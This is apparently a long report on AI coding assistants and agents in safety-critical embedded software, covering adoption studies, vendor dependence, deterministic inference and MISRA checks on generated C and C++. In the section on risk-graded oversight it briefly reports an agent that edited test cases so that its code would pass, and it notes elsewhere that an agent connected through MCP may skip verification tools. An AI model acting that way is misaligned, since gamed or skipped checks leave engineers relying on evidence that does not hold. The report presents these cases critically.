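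The last three practices are organisational. Companies train their staff through workshops, mentoring and "acceleration teams". They hold hackathons, short events at which developers try out tools together. They also connect their engineering tools to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open interface that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A team writes one small server program for its compiler and another for its requirements database, and any assistant that supports MCP can then use both.

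MCP gives a company a single place to log what agents do and to refuse access, but it can also be used to widen their access. The electronics company wanted all its tools behind MCP so that its agents "don't have any limitations". Sun and Staron cite that remark as evidence of governance as well as of standardisation, but it describes removing limits on agents, which fits governance poorly.

An agent connected through MCP normally decides which tools to call, so it may skip a check. The AUMOVIO assistant also runs on MCP, but Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers start its verification tool directly, reasoning that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". For the pressure sensor driver, static analysis should therefore run on every change, whether or not the agent calls it.

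### The fourteen obstacles

Sun and Staron group the obstacles under the same three themes as the practices: workflow, governance and adoption. Sorting them by kind makes it easier to see which ones relate to a safety standard.

| Kind | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Technical | Output that varies between runs; no reliable way to version prompts, models and toolchains; links between models, prompts and binaries that are hard to maintain for ten years or more |
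| Legal and regulatory | No established way to certify generated artefacts; unclear ownership and licensing; dependence on AI vendors; changing regulation; strict demands for auditability |
| Organisational | Metrics that discourage trials; fear and scepticism among developers; too few people with both AI and domain skills; uneven adoption; departments that do not share what they learn; leaders' ambitions without a mandate or resources |

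The six organisational obstacles could affect a bank or a web shop just as much. Four obstacles affect what a safety team can do with generated code.

An engineer at the electronics company said that it was unclear how to certify agentic systems "when models keep changing". This remark is about certifying the agent, but Sun and Staron define the obstacle as certifying the code and other artefacts that agents produce. A route already exists for code, since a generated driver can go through the same review, analysis and testing as a handwritten one. That route does not cover cases where the company wants to drop some of those checks because it trusts the agent, or where the output cannot be compiled or tested.

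Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a safety-regulated company that built an experimental pipeline in which several agents broke down malfunction scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. A human made only the final evaluation. The company could not use the pipeline for safety work because its output varied, which made it impossible to document the required limits on its behaviour. The caution seems justified, because in a car one severity rating that is too low could lower the ASIL of a whole group of requirements.

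**Productivity metrics.** Many teams work in sprints of a few weeks and track their velocity, the amount of planned work they finish in each sprint. An engineer who spends several days learning to use an agent finishes less in that sprint. Developers at the electronics company hesitated to try AI tools because doing so made them "appear less productive".

The same metric, velocity, can overstate the tools' benefits later on. If a team counts a function as finished when the code is merged, an agent will raise the team's velocity even if reviewers and testers take on the extra work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a longitudinal study of engineers in general, found that AI often increased throughput while shifting effort into supervision, correction and verification. Velocity is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to start a trial or judging whether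 it has worked. Staron's blog post about the four-company study, *The close future of software engineering*, refers to "substantial productivity gains", but the study did not measure output, time or defects.

**Code ownership.** An engineer at the communications company said, "we don't know who owns the generated code". If the code reproduces somebody else's work, the company could be breaking a licence. The company might also have no enforceable rights in code that a model wrote, which matters if it has promised a customer that it owns everything it delivers. The company runs compliance checks on its repositories. Such checks can find copied fragments, but they cannot establish who owns the rest.

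**Dependence on vendors.** Many of the companies' tools run on models owned by others. The communications company's engineer said vendors "can change the model or access terms anytime". When a vendor withdraws a model, prompts and instruction files that the team tuned to it may work less well with the new one, and any evaluation of the old model no longer applies. If an engineer finds a fault in one generated function, the team also cannot rerun the old model to see which other requests would have produced the same fault. The finished product still works, since the company has the source code and the compiler.

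An engineer at the electronics company said that the team could check in a ten-year-old compiler "but not the LLM". This is true of a model that exists only on a vendor's servers, but a company can archive a model it runs on its own machines. One of the 12 companies in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study used locally hosted models partly for this reason. The company found them less capable than the large cloud models and costly to adapt to its own programming languages. Companies that rely on an outside vendor have to negotiate continued access to old versions in the contract.

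### Top-down and bottom-up adoption

Sun and Staron found two ways of introducing the tools. In top-down adoption, managers set the goals and provide common infrastructure, which brings funding and consistent rules but can stifle local ideas. In bottom-up adoption, engineers experiment by themselves. They learn quickly, but each team ends up with its own habits, and gaps may go unnoticed. The machinery company's engineers wanted more direction from management, because their leaders favoured AI without giving them a mandate to use it. Another participant said that management was pushing AI but that the small experimenting teams "really learn how it works". Sun and Staron recommend combining the two approaches, with managers setting limits and incentives and teams adapting the tools to their work.

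Engineers do not always keep to the tools their managers approve. Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Between Policy and Practice*, interviewed 17 people at three German organisations between March and May 2025. Four worked at a large carmaker's software site, whose work includes cockpit software and over-the-air updates. Compliance staff and top management chose the tools there, licensing GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot but not ChatGPT. Several interviewees still used ChatGPT for work, under an informal understanding that they did so in their "private time".

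A second organisation in the study, a software company with about 150 employees, had much more elaborate rules. It kept a list of permitted tools, required management approval and had an expert group examine new requests. ChatGPT was not on the list, but employees still used it more than any other tool. The company's policy called for at least two training sessions a year, but interviewees either had not heard of them or said the sessions only explained the policy. Employees who know the rules but have not learned to work with the permitted tools have a reason to go back to the one they know.

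*Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun and Staron co-authored, examines the same question inside one embedded systems company with about 20,000 employees. The researchers held a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in April 2026. The paper's description of the method gives the number of participants as 40, but its conclusion gives it as 100. Participants said the main obstacles to adoption were the lack of a strategy and of a common way of working. They worried that a central AI group would become a "super team" while everyone else fell behind, and they doubted that engineers could work on AI part-time, because urgent projects would always come first. They preferred central standards combined with an "AI ambassador" in each affected team.

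This is close to the mixture that Sun and Staron had recommended. It is only weak independent confirmation, because the research groups overlap and the researchers wrote the answer options. The participants were scrum masters (who coordinate a team's work), managers, architects and product owners. They predicted that programmers would need the most retraining, but programmers were not one of the groups represented.

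Safety-critical work adds a more specific reason to divide the responsibility. A central office can negotiate with vendors, check how they handle data and keep unsafe tools out, but it cannot classify an assistant under ISO 26262 once for the whole company. The classification depends on how each project checks the assistant's output, so project teams have to classify even approved tools themselves.

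### Reproducibility as functional equivalence

One participant said carmakers can rebuild an entire development environment from fifteen years ago, but cannot archive a model in the same way. Sun and Staron therefore suggest that reproducibility may have to mean "functional equivalence under fixed constraints" instead of byte-for-byte identity. They say this would match certification practice in other regulated fields, but do not name any.

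Archiving the generated source code removes much of the difficulty. The old compiler can build the same binary from it in 2041 even if the model no longer exists, just as it can from code by an engineer who has since retired. The team needs functional equivalence only if it wants to discard the code and generate it again. It would then be treating the prompt as the original, much as teams that use Simulink treat their diagrams, and the C code as a by-product.

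Suppose the brake supplier does this with the function that checks whether speed readings are plausible, and a newer model writes a new version. Somebody then has to show that the new version is equivalent to something. If the supplier compares it with the written requirement, showing equivalence is just ordinary verification, in which engineers review, analyse and test the function like any other that has changed.

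The idea saves work only if the supplier compares the new function with the old one and reuses the old test results. The supplier then has to show that the two functions agree on every input. Two speeds and a time interval, each stored as a 16-bit number, can be combined in 2^48 ways, or about 280 trillion. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take almost nine years, or longer if the function also remembers earlier readings. A formal proof could cover every case, but the tool that produced it would be replacing tests, so in aviation it would have to be qualified under criterion 2, at TQL-4 for Level A or B software. Even with a proof, the new function would keep any mistake in the old one.

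The "fixed constraints" must also include time and memory. Zinovyeva and colleagues noticed that generated functions tend to check pointers and value ranges even where another part of the program has already done so. Human authors often leave out checks they know are redundant. The extra branches take up memory and can lengthen the worst-case execution time, so two versions of the speed check could return the same answer for every pair of readings while only one meets its deadline.

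So a company that wants to claim the new version is equivalent to the old one needs evidence that does not come from the model that wrote it. For a single function, testing the new code from scratch will often take less work than establishing equivalence, and editing the old code by hand will usually take even less.

### Oversight graded by risk

Participants agreed that people must review safety-critical and compliance-critical software, but thought that companies could automate more of the work on documentation, test generation and builds that never reach a customer. Based on these views, Sun and Staron also propose a "risk-tiered autonomy model", in which human oversight of agents depends on the type of artefact and on how reliable the agent has proved to be.

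Grading by risk is sensible, and the standards already do it, but the type of artefact is a poor measure of risk. For example, the brake supplier's case for leaving its assistant unqualified depends on the tests, so an error in a generated test can be as dangerous as an error in the code. It is also harder to notice, because everything appears to work.

An agent can also weaken sound tests. A participant in Kjellberg and colleagues' workshop described an agent that "started fixing test cases instead of solving the code". The participant thought the team had caught this only because it still had sharp developers. A simple precaution would be to deny the agent permission to change the tests its code has to pass.

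Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) grade oversight differently in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, including people in driver assistance, defence, telecoms and banking. They propose that an organisation should match an agent's authority to the checks on its output, the quality and protection of its data, the barriers around it, and the human supervision. The aim is to avoid both the danger of too much authority and the needless friction of too many safeguards on a modest tool. A telecoms architect in the study wanted separate AI systems to write the code and its checks, because otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should".

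This scheme handles the test example better because it takes into account what would catch an agent's mistake. But Bosch and colleagues derived it from the same 18 interviews they use to illustrate it, and they present it as a hypothesis for others to test. The interviews cover both AI inside products and AI that helps write software, and the two are not always easy to separate. No one in the sample came from a medical device company. The only interviewee from commercial aviation develops software that schedules airline crews, not software that flies aircraft.

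That interviewee reported that AI now generates 22 per cent of his company's production code. He relies on measuring results, and thousands of crew members will notice if their schedules look wrong. Bosch and colleagues call this operational trust, and they acknowledge that it works badly when one faulty output could be catastrophic. The architect working on driver assistance aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. AI has little influence on the system's architecture there, somewhat more on individual components, and a growing role in restructuring small modules. Oversight there already varies with risk, judged by how far a mistake could spread.

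Sun and Staron imagine that agents might one day gain "certified autonomy", as compilers have. One of their participants pointed out that engineers let compilers optimise code without checking every instruction, and said that "maybe one day we'll trust AI agents the same way". But engineers came to trust compilers that were backed by a language standard and large test suites, and they still test the compiled program.

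An agent that does one narrow job could get some similar backing if a company froze the model, defined a correct result and kept a list of the agent's mistakes. A participant in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues asked for such a list, saying that engineers in safety-related fields need to know "the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

A good track record would provide only limited assurance. If an agent completed 3,000 tasks in a row without a fault, the company could be 95 per cent confident that its fault rate was below one in 1,000, provided that later tasks resembled the earlier ones. A program with 5,000 functions might still contain several faulty ones, and the company would have to restart the count whenever the vendor changed the model. Such a record could justify lighter review of internal documentation, but not dropping the review of an ASIL D function, because the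 standards require evidence about that specific function.

In interviews at four companies, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that the most advanced use in production so far was giving agents bounded tasks such as code review or fault analysis. All four companies required a human to verify the results, and one that was subject to safety regulation required two evaluators for code review.

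## Does the same prompt give the same code? Experiments on repeatability

One safety-regulated company in the interview studies kept an agent pipeline out of its safety work because its output varied between runs. Since September 2025, engineers have known how to remove most of that variation from a model they host themselves. Whether this would help such a company depends on where the variation comes from and what the company wants to prove.

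### Why the output varies

Part of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. A seed (a starting number for the random number generator) can make the software repeat the same draws, and setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the top-scoring token instead of drawing one. Some vendors do not let users set the temperature, as with GPT-5 (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). Where the setting exists, its default differs between providers and may change over time, according to *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025). A team that leaves it unset can get different code without having changed anything.

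Even at temperature zero, rounding can change which token scores highest. Models commonly calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format that moves in steps of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. The processor rounds each sum to the nearest step, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it starts from 1, it rounds away each small number in turn and ends at exactly 1.

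The same effect can change a program. For example, a model at temperature zero has written "if (pressure" in code for the valve that must close when the pressure reaches 8 bar. The score of ">" is 1.0078. The score of ">=" is the sum of 1 and four contributions of 0.003, so its exact value is 1.012 and the model should choose ">=".

| Order of addition | Score of ">=" in BF16 | Score of ">" | Token chosen |
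|---|---|---|---|
| The four small numbers first, then 1 | 1.0156 | 1.0078 | ">=" |
| 1 first, then the small numbers one at a time | 1 | 1.0078 | ">" |

The model computes every later token from text that includes the operator it chose. After ">=", it might write the comment "close at the limit" and a test that expects a closed valve at 8 bar. After ">", it might write "close above the limit" and a test that expects an open valve at the same pressure. Each program passes its own test, but only the first meets the requirement.

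These numbers are hypothetical, and a real score depends on far more additions, but Yuan and colleagues recorded a real flip of this kind. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects are significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Rounding therefore matters mostly where no option is close to certain, which in code may well be where the requirement is vague.

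*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changing order of additions to the batch size, meaning the number of requests that the server processes together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. The company rejects the common explanation, shared by Yuan and colleagues, that the order changes because GPU cores finish at unpredictable times, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical results every time. Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, so their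 measurements fit the company's account too.

Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used, just as it can change which token is chosen. On some servers, tokens from different users may also share a sub-network's limited capacity, so one user's request can affect another's answer.

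The input or the model itself can also change. A vendor may add hidden instructions to each prompt, which can include today's date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the date affected the results, and that the model tested returned identical outputs once the date was held fixed. The vendor may also replace the model without changing its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023.

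### From ChatGPT to coding agents

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurement of repeatability for code. They sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times, ran the five resulting Python programs on the same tests and compared the outputs. The table gives the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs.

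| Benchmark | Problems | No agreement at temperature 1 | No agreement at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming competitions) | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS (interview and competition problems) | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures are out of date. They also partly reflect how hard the problems were, because correct programs usually give the same output while wrong ones can give many different outputs. The average CodeContests program passed only 16 per cent of its tests. The HumanEval results are more informative because the problems are easier. At temperature 1, the same prompt produced one program that passed every test and another that passed none for 39.63 per cent of HumanEval problems.

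Setting the temperature to zero made the CodeContests programs much more alike, but their average pass rate barely changed, from 16 to 15 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues listed hypotheses for the remaining variation, including rounding and mixture-of-experts routing, but did not establish its cause.

The closest repetition on newer models covers a single task. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked each model up to 50 times, at temperature zero, to write a priority queue, a structure that always returns the most urgent item first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote exactly the same text every time, but its Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 30 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the experiment. Mistral Medium produced 50 different programs in 50 runs.

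Some of these differences were harmless. All 50 of Mistral's Python programs passed their tests. In Rust, ten runs of Opus 4.6 produced six versions, which differed in names, comments and structure, but each passed all 28 tests. The differences among Mistral's Rust programs were more serious, since only 31 of the 50 compiled. The behaviour of generated code probably varies more on harder work than on a textbook exercise that every model can solve in Python.

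Jacopin also found that output changed between model versions, which no temperature setting would prevent. When the prompt included the 28 Rust tests, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all the tests, while Opus 4.6 kept them. A team that archives tests from the model's output could therefore gain or lose part of its evidence after a routine model upgrade.

Agents can diverge at more points, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) ten times on 500 real software issues, using two agent programs and two temperature settings. The share of issues that an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst run. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and setting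 the temperature to zero never reduced the spread. Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of issues on an average attempt but solved only 49.1 per cent five times out of five.

Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at zero with the same agent program. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. A team that chooses temperature zero for predictability should therefore check how it affects code quality.

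Commercial agents also vary between runs. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), Claude Code preserved the original function in 67.1 to 71.9 per cent of cases across five runs of the same improvement tasks. The code can differ widely even when the averages are steady. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that Claude was the most consistent of four models in the number of steps it took, yet its patches for the same task had a similarity of only 0.13, compared with 0.42 for Google's Gemini.

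### Deterministic inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of server load by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight. The prompt asked for prose, but a model uses the same arithmetic to generate code.

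The company then rewrote the three operations in which the model adds up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones). The new versions are "batch-invariant", meaning they add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, so routing evidently does not prevent repeatable output once the order of addition is fixed.

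The fix makes the software slower, because it can no longer split each sum in whichever way is fastest. In a test with a smaller model and 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens, the total time rose from 26 seconds to 55. An improved attention step reduced it to 42 seconds, still 62 per cent longer than normal.

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's mode slows inference by 34 per cent on average. In one of its tests, 50 trials of the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode and one in the deterministic mode. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, so output can be repeatable above temperature zero. It did not support mixture-of-experts models at launch, but SGLang's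 current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with one.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta version, with some features still under development. The mode runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. The developers have tested it on models that include DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

An engineer generating one function will barely notice a slowdown of a third, but a company whose agents run all day will have to buy more GPUs to compensate. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

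Batch invariance protects against changes in server load, but not in hardware or software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may return a different value. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change the output, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses.

Calculating with more digits makes a model's results more repeatable. Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model on easy coding problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the top-scoring token. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these set-ups was 1.67 percentage points in the 16-bit BF16 format and 0.37 in a 32-bit format. A company that wants identical text therefore has to preserve the whole set-up, including the hardware, batch size and number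 format.

### When the vendor withdraws the model

Most engineers use a model on a vendor's servers, where the most they can do to make output repeatable is fix the seed and set the temperature to zero. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" at repeatability. Each response includes a "fingerprint" of the server configuration, so customers can tell when OpenAI changes it, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer responses tend to vary more. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in one programming interface and left it out of a newer one.

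| Method | What can still change the output | After the vendor withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and temperature zero on a vendor's server | Server load, hardware, software updates, hidden instructions | The company cannot rerun any prompt |
| Deterministic mode on the company's own server | A different GPU, number of GPUs or software version | Reruns work if the company kept the weights and the set-up |
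| Archived open-weight model on preserved hardware and software | Failure or replacement of the old hardware | Reruns work, but nobody improves or supports the model |

The last two methods are best used together. An archived model can still give different answers under different loads unless it runs in a deterministic mode or the company processes one request at a time. A deterministic mode is of no use once the vendor has withdrawn the weights, unless the company has archived them. A vendor could also offer deterministic inference on its own servers, but only until it withdrew the model.

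Qwen3-235B's 235 billion parameters take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model fits on an ordinary disk. The archive must also include the serving software, the GPU drivers, the settings and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. For an agent, it must include the compiler and other tools too, because their messages become part of the model's input.

Hardware is harder to preserve because an aircraft can outlast several generations of GPU. The company would have to store spare machines and test them from time to time. In principle, it could avoid this by running the model with a slow program that fixes the order and rounding of every operation, so that the output does not depend on the chip. But it would have to use that program from the start, since a later rerun can match only code generated with the same arithmetic.

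An archived model's abilities also stay fixed. After ten years, engineers would probably use it only to investigate old code and would write new code with a better tool.

### Does generation need to be repeatable?

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a company should ask whether variation between model runs reaches the process it needs to control, and that it does not have to make every run deterministic. In embedded development, version control can keep this variation out of the product. The model may offer five versions of a function, but the team commits one, verifies it and builds the product from it, so nobody needs to generate that version again.

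Repeatability also does not prevent errors. In the valve example, a deterministic server that added the numbers in the unlucky order would write ">" every time. Errors recur even when the text varies. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write C++ programs for 851 competition tasks, three times each at temperature 1. They ran the programs with tools that detect memory errors and arithmetic overflow. The share of programs with such errors was between 8.2 and 10.3 per cent, and it varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three rounds for any one model.

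An error rate can stay steady even if different tasks fail each time. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures coincide, using twelve models and 224 problems. Different programs for the same problem failed on the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance, especially when one model had written them. When the researchers simulated a majority vote among several programs from one model, the gain in reliability was less than 30 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Generating the code again with the same model is therefore a weak way to find its mistakes.

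Adding a human-written program increases variety more than raising the model's temperature does. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired generated programs with human-written ones on three small problems. The pairing improved reliability by a factor of about 2 to 15, depending on the problem, and the model's temperature did not affect the gain.

Defenders of repeatability can argue that it still matters after the code is stored, because teams have to maintain the code, auditors may ask where it came from, and some companies will want to qualify the generator.

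Maintenance is a weak argument for deterministic generation. If the valve's limit changes from 8 to 7.5 bar in 2035, the prompt changes too, and even a deterministic model may return a very different function. An engineer who edits the stored code instead changes a single line and knows which tests to repeat. Exact regeneration matters only to a team that keeps the prompt and discards the code, and only if that team cannot show functional equivalence instead. For other teams, a deterministic mode is mainly useful for debugging. If an engineer rewords an instruction file and the code changes, the engineer knows that the wording caused the change, not the server load.

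Auditing is a better reason to want repeatable generation. A generation record may list the model and prompt used to write a function, but without repeatable generation an auditor has to take the record on trust. With an archived model and a deterministic mode, the auditor can rerun the prompt and compare the new output with the original character by character. A match would support the record, but it would not show that the function is correct, and the safety standards mainly require evidence of correctness.

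Tool qualification makes the strongest case for repeatable output, because it relies on testing the tool. If the output depends on server load, a test that passes under light load may fail under heavy load. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers took the rarer path at the 103rd token. If each run is independent, a tester who repeats the prompt five times has a 96 per cent chance of never seeing that path, and would need about 370 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With a deterministic mode, one run shows what the tool does with that prompt in that configuration. The tester still learns little about other prompts, because a language model has no written translation rules that would connect them.

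Repeatability is more useful when the model checks code than when it writes it. Engineers can review and test a generated function whether or not the model would produce it again. But if a company lets a model replace part of a code review, no later step may catch what the model misses. An assessor can't rely much on a checker that reports a missing range check on one run and misses it on the next. With a deterministic mode, the company could plant known faults in sample code and find out which ones the checker misses every time, although the mode would not help it find more faults.

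## Generated C and C++ tested against coding rules and in simulation

Checking generated C and C++ against the MISRA rules with static analysis takes less effort than compiling the code, running tests or trying it in a simulator. Researchers have applied all of these checks to generated code since 2025, and the number of rule violations has poorly predicted whether the code works.

### Three MISRA rules in code

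MISRA C has three categories of rule. Code must follow mandatory rules without exception. A team may break a required rule if it documents and justifies the deviation, and should normally follow advisory rules. MISRA C++:2008, an older set of rules for C++, uses similar categories.

Required rule 5-0-10 of MISRA C++:2008 deals with small integers, which C and C++ convert to a wider type before calculating. This conversion can leave unwanted bits in the result.

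```c
uint8_t mask = 0x0FU;                  /* 0000 1111 */
uint8_t a = ~mask >> 4;                /* 1111 1111 */
uint8_t b = (uint8_t)(~mask) >> 4;     /* 0000 1111 */
```

The programmer wants to invert eight bits and shift the upper four down. On a typical 32-bit processor, the inversion in the second line produces 32 bits, and the shift moves four of the extra bits into the result. The third line follows the rule by immediately converting the inverted value back to eight bits.

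Rule 15.5 of MISRA C:2012 is advisory and asks for a single exit at the end of each function.

```c
if (data == NULL) { return 0U; }       /* first exit */
/* ... calculate the checksum ... */
return crc;                            /* second exit */
```

Early returns, which many programmers consider good style, are dangerous in a function that switches off interrupts, because the function may exit without switching them back on.

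Rule 18.1, a required rule in the same standard, forbids pointer arithmetic that leads outside an array.

```c
next = next + *next;    /* jump by the distance stored in the packet */
```

If a damaged 12-byte packet contains the distance 200, the pointer points to unrelated memory, which the program may then read or overwrite. A checker counts this as one violation, the same as a harmless early return.

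### Counting violations

In the first of two comparisons, Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five assistants for C++ code that implements "popular Checksum algorithms" and complies fully with MISRA C++. A checksum is a short value calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. Umer checked the code with PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser.

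| Assistant | Lines of code | Violations | Violations per 100 lines | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 22 | Failed, 2 errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 26 | Successful |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 37 | Successful, 2 warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 49 | Successful |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 129 | Successful, 3 warnings |

None of the programs complied with the coding rules, and the one with the fewest violations did not compile. The ranking could easily change, because it is based on one program per assistant and the programs used different algorithms. A single line can also add many violations. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 came from one list of test bytes, which would never go into a product.

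ChatGPT's checksum code broke Rule 5-0-10 in the expression `(sum2 << 8U) | sum1`. The violation was harmless here because an earlier line keeps `sum2` at 254 or below, so the shifted value still fits into 16 bits. When Umer gave ChatGPT the line and the text of the rule, it added the missing conversion.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a report from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, Öztop (2026) specified the task more tightly and also tested whether the code worked. In December 2025, Öztop asked six assistants to write two C routines, three times each, and required full MISRA compliance. The first, CRC16, calculates a checksum by shifting and combining bits. The second, COBS, removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark the end of a packet. It replaces each zero with the distance to the next one, so 11 22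 00 33 becomes 03 11 22 02 33.

| Assistant | CRC16: average violations | CRC16: runs that worked first time | COBS: average violations | COBS: runs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a compilation fix |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
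| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

On COBS, Claude had the fewest violations and the most broken code. Öztop calls this a "compliance paradox" and suggests that Claude may be "over-optimizing" for coding standards at the expense of the logic. The evidence for this is weak. On CRC16, Claude had the most violations, yet all three of its programs worked. Among the other assistants on COBS, the two with the fewest violations were also the two whose programs all worked in the end. Three runs are also too few to show much, since a model that succeeds two-thirds of the time will have at most one success in three runs about a quarter of the time.

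The prompt may also have contributed. It specified zero as the delimiter that ends a packet, but also required a check that the encoded output contained no zeros. Claude's two failures consisted of extra zeros in the output, which could have come from appending the delimiter as the prompt specified.

The same caution applies to the violation counts. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, which gave the checker more code in which to find violations. Early returns account for 68 of the 132 violations on COBS. Öztop describes them as strictly prohibited, but Rule 15.5, which covers them, is only advisory. The three violations of Rule 18.1, all in decoders, matter more than the 68 early returns.

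Developers can reduce the number of MISRA violations in generated code. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks with 20 runs per condition, using condensed rule texts and the newer MISRA C++:2023. In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues train models on a static analyser's results. With either approach, compliant code still needs testing, and Gou and colleagues note that C code can pass its unit tests and still violate MISRA.

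### Why compliant code can be wrong

MISRA rules restrict how a program may use the language, but they don't specify what a particular program should do. In the valve example, `pressure > limit` and `pressure >= limit` both comply, but only the second is correct. A static analyser could find the error in the first only if it had the requirement in a form it could check.

A low violation count can also reflect coding habits that suit the checker. Zinovyeva and colleagues compared generated functions with AUMOVIO's own production code, using simple checkers that search the text for patterns inspired by MISRA and the automotive architecture standard AUTOSAR. On 574 C functions, the best configuration, an open-weight Qwen model with the rules in its prompt, averaged 1.22 violations, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' code. On 248 C++ functions, whose rules depend more on the company's own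 conventions, the engineers did better, averaging 0.84 compared with 1.25 for the best model.

Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the model writes safer C. The checkers give higher scores to code with redundant checks, which generated code tends to contain, and lower scores to engineers' code that omits them. The researchers did not compile or test the functions, so nobody knows how many of the high-scoring ones worked.

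A checker can also reject code for faults outside that code. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which generated modules had to pass a compiler, a prover and a MISRA check in turn. Generated versions of one module failed because the MISRA check reported violations of required rules. The existing reference version of the module also fails this check if the tool includes its header files, but passes without them.

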